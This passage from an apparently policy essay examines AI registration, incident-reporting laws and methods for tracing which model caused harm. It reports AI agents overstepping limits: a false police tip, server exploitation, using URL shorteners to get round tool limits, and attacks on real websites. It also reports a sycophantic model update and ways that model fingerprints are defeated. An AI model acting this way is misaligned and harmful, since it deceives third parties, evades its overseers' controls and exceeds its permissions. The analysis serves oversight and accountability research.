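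Companies that rent out computing power could help by checking models before running them. If they refused only files whose hashes were on a list of suspended models, a user could get past them by changing one weight. If they ran only files whose hashes were registered, that would not work, but a student who fine-tuned a model to write better Welsh would have to register her version. A government could limit the second rule to customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. Small users of dangerous models would escape it, and so would anyone with enough chips of their own.

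### Millions of agents

Suppose ten million people each give an agent one task a day, and each agent starts 17 copies of itself, as in the home internet story. That makes 180 million agents a day, or about 2,100 a second. Software can issue registration numbers that fast, but no office could examine the entries, and most of the agents would have finished their tasks before anyone looked.

A practical registry would list fewer things. Each entry could stand for a long-running agent or the business that operates it, and the registered agent or business would then issue temporary credentials to its helpers. The state could begin with agents that sign contracts or handle money. Hadfield proposes registering individual agents but doesn't say whether 17 copies count as one agent or 17, so a legislature that adopted her plan would have to decide.

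If banks and large shops refused to deal with unregistered agents, owners would have a reason to register them. A business could check an agent's entry automatically before accepting its order, and an agent whose registration was revoked would lose most of its commercial value. An agent that passed for a human customer would still avoid the check. Banks are a sensible place to start because they already have to identify their customers. *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks* (Faridi, 2026) reports that New York's financial regulator, which also houses the RAISE office, asked on 3 December how companies deploy and supervise agents that carry out consumers' instructions. This is only a request for information.

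Checking also has to be quick. Hadfield suggests that software might verify a model's registration each time a customer calls the model. For a service with a billion requests a day, that means about 11,600 checks a second, and a fault in the register could halt every business that depends on it. A simpler design would give each registered model or agent a signed certificate that lasts an hour. Customers could check the signature themselves, and a suspension would take effect when the certificate expired. Certificates that lasted longer would let businesses keep working through longer register outages, but a dangerous model or agent could stay in use for longer after being suspended.

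The power to suspend can be dangerous. An official who could stop Company A's model could disrupt every hospital and newspaper that relied on it, and might do so for a bad reason. Any law that creates this power should specify what evidence an official needs and how quickly a company can appeal. New York's Act is more cautious, since its registration section provides for fines after notice and a hearing but not for suspending a company's entry.

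### What a register keeps secret, and what it never learns

Developers will disclose more about a model's weaknesses if rivals and potential attackers can't read the entry, which is a good reason for Hadfield's register of models to be confidential. But confidentiality would prevent Mira's user from finding out whether Company A had warned the government about bad medical advice. A register could publish each model's name, version, responsible company and current status, and restrict test results and training details to officials. A court could order the release of the restricted information when a case depended on it.

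Secrecy is harder to deal with when a developer has not filed anything. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that leading developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face in July were instances of an unreleased research model. Under Hadfield's plan, a developer registers a model when it wants to deploy it, so such a register might not have listed this one. In the EU, a developer could argue that the duty to notify doesn't cover a model it never intends to release.

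New York partly covers this gap outside its register. Like California, it normally requires large developers to submit summaries every three months of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. But a model could do a lot in three months. A register meant to show governments what exists should therefore require an entry when a large training run begins, or at the latest when the model first gets access to a company's real systems.

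Officials would still depend on developers to register their models. They could compare the register with records of who had bought or rented large numbers of chips, and question any company that had enough computing power to train a frontier model but no entry. This would work for a new model trained on thousands of chips in one data centre, but it would be much less likely to reveal a small distilled model or a stolen copy of a correctly registered model.

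## What incident reports name, and whether the acting system can be traced

A registry entry for Company A's model helps after an accident only if someone works out that the model was involved. Incident reporting laws are meant to get this information to a government within days. But they apply only to events that meet a legal definition, and most definitions describe something a model or system did.

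### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

A developer must report theft of a frontier model's weights, unauthorised access to them, or loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Finally, it must report a model that deceives it to get round the developer's controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows "materially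 increased catastrophic risk".

All of these concern a frontier model or its weights. Mira's bad advice put one person in hospital, nobody stole anything, and the advice would be hard to describe as a loss of control, so probably nobody would have to report it.

The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not cover which model was involved. A sensible developer would name the model in the statement, but could leave out the version, the prompt and the conversation. The public might not see the report, because the law exempts it from California's public records act.

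Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Its amended definition of an incident closely follows California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of very large harm.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of such an incident, or sooner for deaths and the most widespread harms. Until it has done so, the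 provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule is useful because a company's first instinct is to fix the prompt, which can destroy the evidence.

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty might cover the Mira case, since serious harm to one person is enough. But it would fall on Company A, while Company B has the conversation and the system prompt, so Company A might first learn about the patient from a newspaper.

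Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, such a report should identify the model involved, describe the chain of events, and analyze the cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that contributed to them. A system prompt is an input, so a company that follows the Code should mention a faulty one.

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) offers governments 29 voluntary criteria for describing an incident. The OECD's definition of an incident allows for "one or more AI systems", which suits a group of agents better than a form with room for only one name. The OECD also has a category for hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm.

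| Regime | What the definition describes | Deadline | Model version | System prompt | Persona | Instance or log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A frontier model or its weights | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | No separate item | No item | No item | No item |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No separate item in the 2025 text | No item | No item | No item |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An AI system | 15 days at most | Article 73 lists no items | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed, though providers must keep logs |
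| AI Act with the Code, largest models | An AI system, reported by the model's provider | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The model involved | As a contributing input | No item | Relevant inputs and outputs |
| OECD framework | One or more AI systems | None | Describes the system | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders at 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026. In the message, an invented witness recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near the street in question. The model wrote it while "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal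 data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions".

The tip was marked as spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police found the message in the site's records only after that, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), and called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

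Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal.

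None of the reporting laws would have required a report about the tip. Nobody was hurt, and Claude misled the police, not Anthropic, so the tip wasn't a critical safety incident under California law, whether or not Haiku 4.5 is large enough to be a frontier model. New York's Act was not yet in force and would probably have led to the same answer. Even the Act's broader 2025 text would have required evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a message in a spam folder is weak evidence of that at most. The EU's definition requires actual harm or a breach of rights, and the incident happened in Pennsylvania. Under the OECD's definitions, the tip could count as a hazard because it might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

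A reporting deadline would not have helped much in any case. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about it and nine afterwards. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so Anthropic would have met it. Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour deadline, but even a report within 72 hours would have come more than ten weeks after the tip. To shorten the 72-day delay, a law would have to require developers to search their records regularly, at least for agents that can act on other people's websites.

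A report on this case would need to serve several readers. The police need the time and wording of the tip so they can find and disregard it. Other companies that run Haiku 4.5 need to know the model and the kind of task. A regulator needs to know how many times this happened.

| What a report could record | What is public about the Philadelphia tip | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Warning others who use the model |
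| Instructions | The task, five prohibitions, and no ban on sending forms | Deciding whether clearer instructions would have prevented it |
| Persona | An unnamed witness | Recognising similar messages |
| Instance | The time of one submission | Finding the transcript and running it again |
| Log | Anthropic's quotation from the tip | Letting an outsider check Anthropic's account |
| Frequency | No figure | Judging how serious the problem is |

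The last row shows the largest gap. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed, or what share of runs showed the behaviour. It also left most of the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons to keep names out of a public report, but they do not justify withholding the numbers from a regulator.

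### Logs and signed requests

The police had three sentences typed into a form, with nothing to show that a machine had written them, while Anthropic had the transcript. Provider logs are the only widely used record that can identify an instance, because they show what one running copy read, wrote and did.

Someone still has to search the transcripts. Anthropic began its review in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* indicates the scale of the earlier search. A person who spent one second on each transcript would need 15 years, so software has to do most of the reading. If the software wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, people would have about 48,000 false alarms to check.

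That search found that Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four runs. A report that named only the model, or covered only one of the runs, would not have shown that the attack was repeated.

A full transcript also lets investigators test what caused the behaviour. In the cybersecurity incidents, models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The false instruction can't fully explain the behaviour, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the setting was real. Each incident involved a single instance, which made the experiment much simpler than it would be for a swarm.

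Logs don't help when the provider has deleted them or when someone runs published weights at home. An outsider who doesn't know which company to ask can't use them either. In the home internet story from Arbel and colleagues, the unclaimed Claude gave a build number, but any program can output one.

Signed requests, as in the Web Bot Auth proposal, are harder to fake. Before sending a form, the agent's software uses a private key to sign parts of the request, such as the website's address and the time. The website fetches the operator's public key from a published address and uses it to check the signature. If the Philadelphia site had received and stored such a signature, the police could have called Anthropic the next morning.

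The signature identifies whoever holds the key, normally a company. It identifies an instance only if the company adds a session number or gives each session its own key. The Philadelphia tip came from a well-known company's own test. A law could reasonably require developers to sign everything their test agents send to outside websites.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Without a log or a signature, an investigator may still be able to work out which model is answering behind an app. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat this as a statistical question. The investigator puts the same prompts to the app and to a reference copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and measures how alike the answers are, position by position. The distance between the two sources is:

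*D* = (average match among reference answers) + (average match among app answers) − 2 × (average match between the two groups)

If the app runs the reference model with the same settings, all three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. If the averages are instead 0.40, 0.42 and 0.35, *D* is 0.12. To see whether chance could explain that, the investigator pools all the answers, then splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight of the splits give 0.12 or more, the app is probably not running the reference model with the same settings.

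With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the weights or training them further. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. With a false alarm rate of 5%, only one or two of the 31 would fail by chance if they all ran the published weights, so chance can't account for 11.

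A positive result shows that something has changed, but not what. If Company B rewrote Mira's system prompt, the answers would change even though the weights had not, and the test could also come back positive. An investigator would need the prompt, or access to the model without it, to tell a prompt change from a weight change.

Later work shows that an investigator's ability to detect a changed model depends heavily on their access. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text struggle when a provider makes a subtle substitution, such as a compressed version of the same model, or swaps the model for only some requests. Some services reveal the probability the model gave to each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning,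 with one token of output per request. Many providers don't reveal them, but a law could require providers to share them with accredited investigators.

Those methods check whether an app still runs a particular model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) instead picks the model from a list. With as few as eight carefully chosen questions, it identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, even when system prompts varied. A new fine-tuned variant such as Mira's would not be on the list, and the method might match it to the most closely related model that is.

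These tests work only if investigators can still query the system. They would have been useless to the Philadelphia police, who had one short message from an instance that had stopped running. In the Mira case, they could show which model the app uses today, but the app may have used a different one on the evening of the bad advice.

### Fingerprints that survive fine-tuning

If Company B denied using Company A's weights, Company A could look for a fingerprint, a feature that stays in a model after further training. A developer can plant one before release by training the model to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret phrase. Anyone who later types the phrase into a suspect app and gets that reply has good evidence of where the weights came from.

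Each use of a secret phrase may reveal it to the company under suspicion, so a developer needs a large supply. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 such phrases into an 8-billion-weight Llama model without noticeably reducing its abilities, and the phrases persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning is a mild test, because the person doing it isn't trying to remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues acted as a dishonest host and defeated ten out of ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful to its customers.

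Another approach, which needs no planted phrase, relies on the order of the training data. Models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to the later texts. Because developers usually shuffle training data at random, a model with an unrelated history should show this pattern only by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less. The test works only if the developer kept a record of the training order and the investigator can obtain the suspect model's probabilities.

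A fingerprint identifies a family of weights. Company A's original, Mira's variant and Company C's assistant would all carry the same fingerprint, so a match would lead to Company A without showing which of the three systems gave the advice. Company A could plant a different fingerprint in each copy it licenses, but everyone who downloads published weights gets the same file.

| Method | What it can identify | What an investigator needs | Main weakness |
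|---|---|---|---|
| Provider log | An instance | The provider's cooperation, or a court order | No log for models people run themselves |
| Signed request | The operator, or an instance if the operator adds a session number | A website that stored the signature | Dishonest agents don't sign |
| Model Equality Testing | Whether an app's answers match a reference model's | Many new answers from both | A new prompt can look like a new model |
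| LLMmap | A model version from a known list | About eight new answers | New variants aren't on the list |
| Fingerprint | A family of weights | Access to the suspect model | A determined host can block planted phrases |

### Why the repair depends on the unit

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad plans and angry impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

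The prompt was the fastest thing to change, but OpenAI attributed the fault to training. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The model had done well in automated tests and trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off.

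If Company A shipped weights with the same fault, a new prompt would protect only Mira's users. Every other product on those weights would stay exposed if the incident report named the prompt as the cause. The fault could instead be in Mira's prompt, as xAI said it was in its Grok incident. In that case, a report that wrongly named the weights could lead ten other companies to withdraw products that worked.

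The Philadelphia case seems to call for changes to more than one layer. A Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that instructions with clear targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers that watch for bad behaviour. Fortune reports that Anthropic is changing its training, and Rijo adds that the company has cut live internet access for internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably. New training helps future models, but a customer who still runs the same version of Haiku 4.5 has to depend on clearer instructions and filters.

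A company often won't know which layer failed when a report is due. Within 72 hours of changing the prompt, OpenAI had said publicly that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, but it didn't publish its detailed account of the rewards until 2 May, about two days after the 72 hours ended. California lets a developer amend its report as it learns more, so a first report could give the exact model version, the prompt and the location of the log, and leave the cause for an amendment. A company can look up those three details in an hour. If it changes the prompt in the meantime, it should keep the old one.
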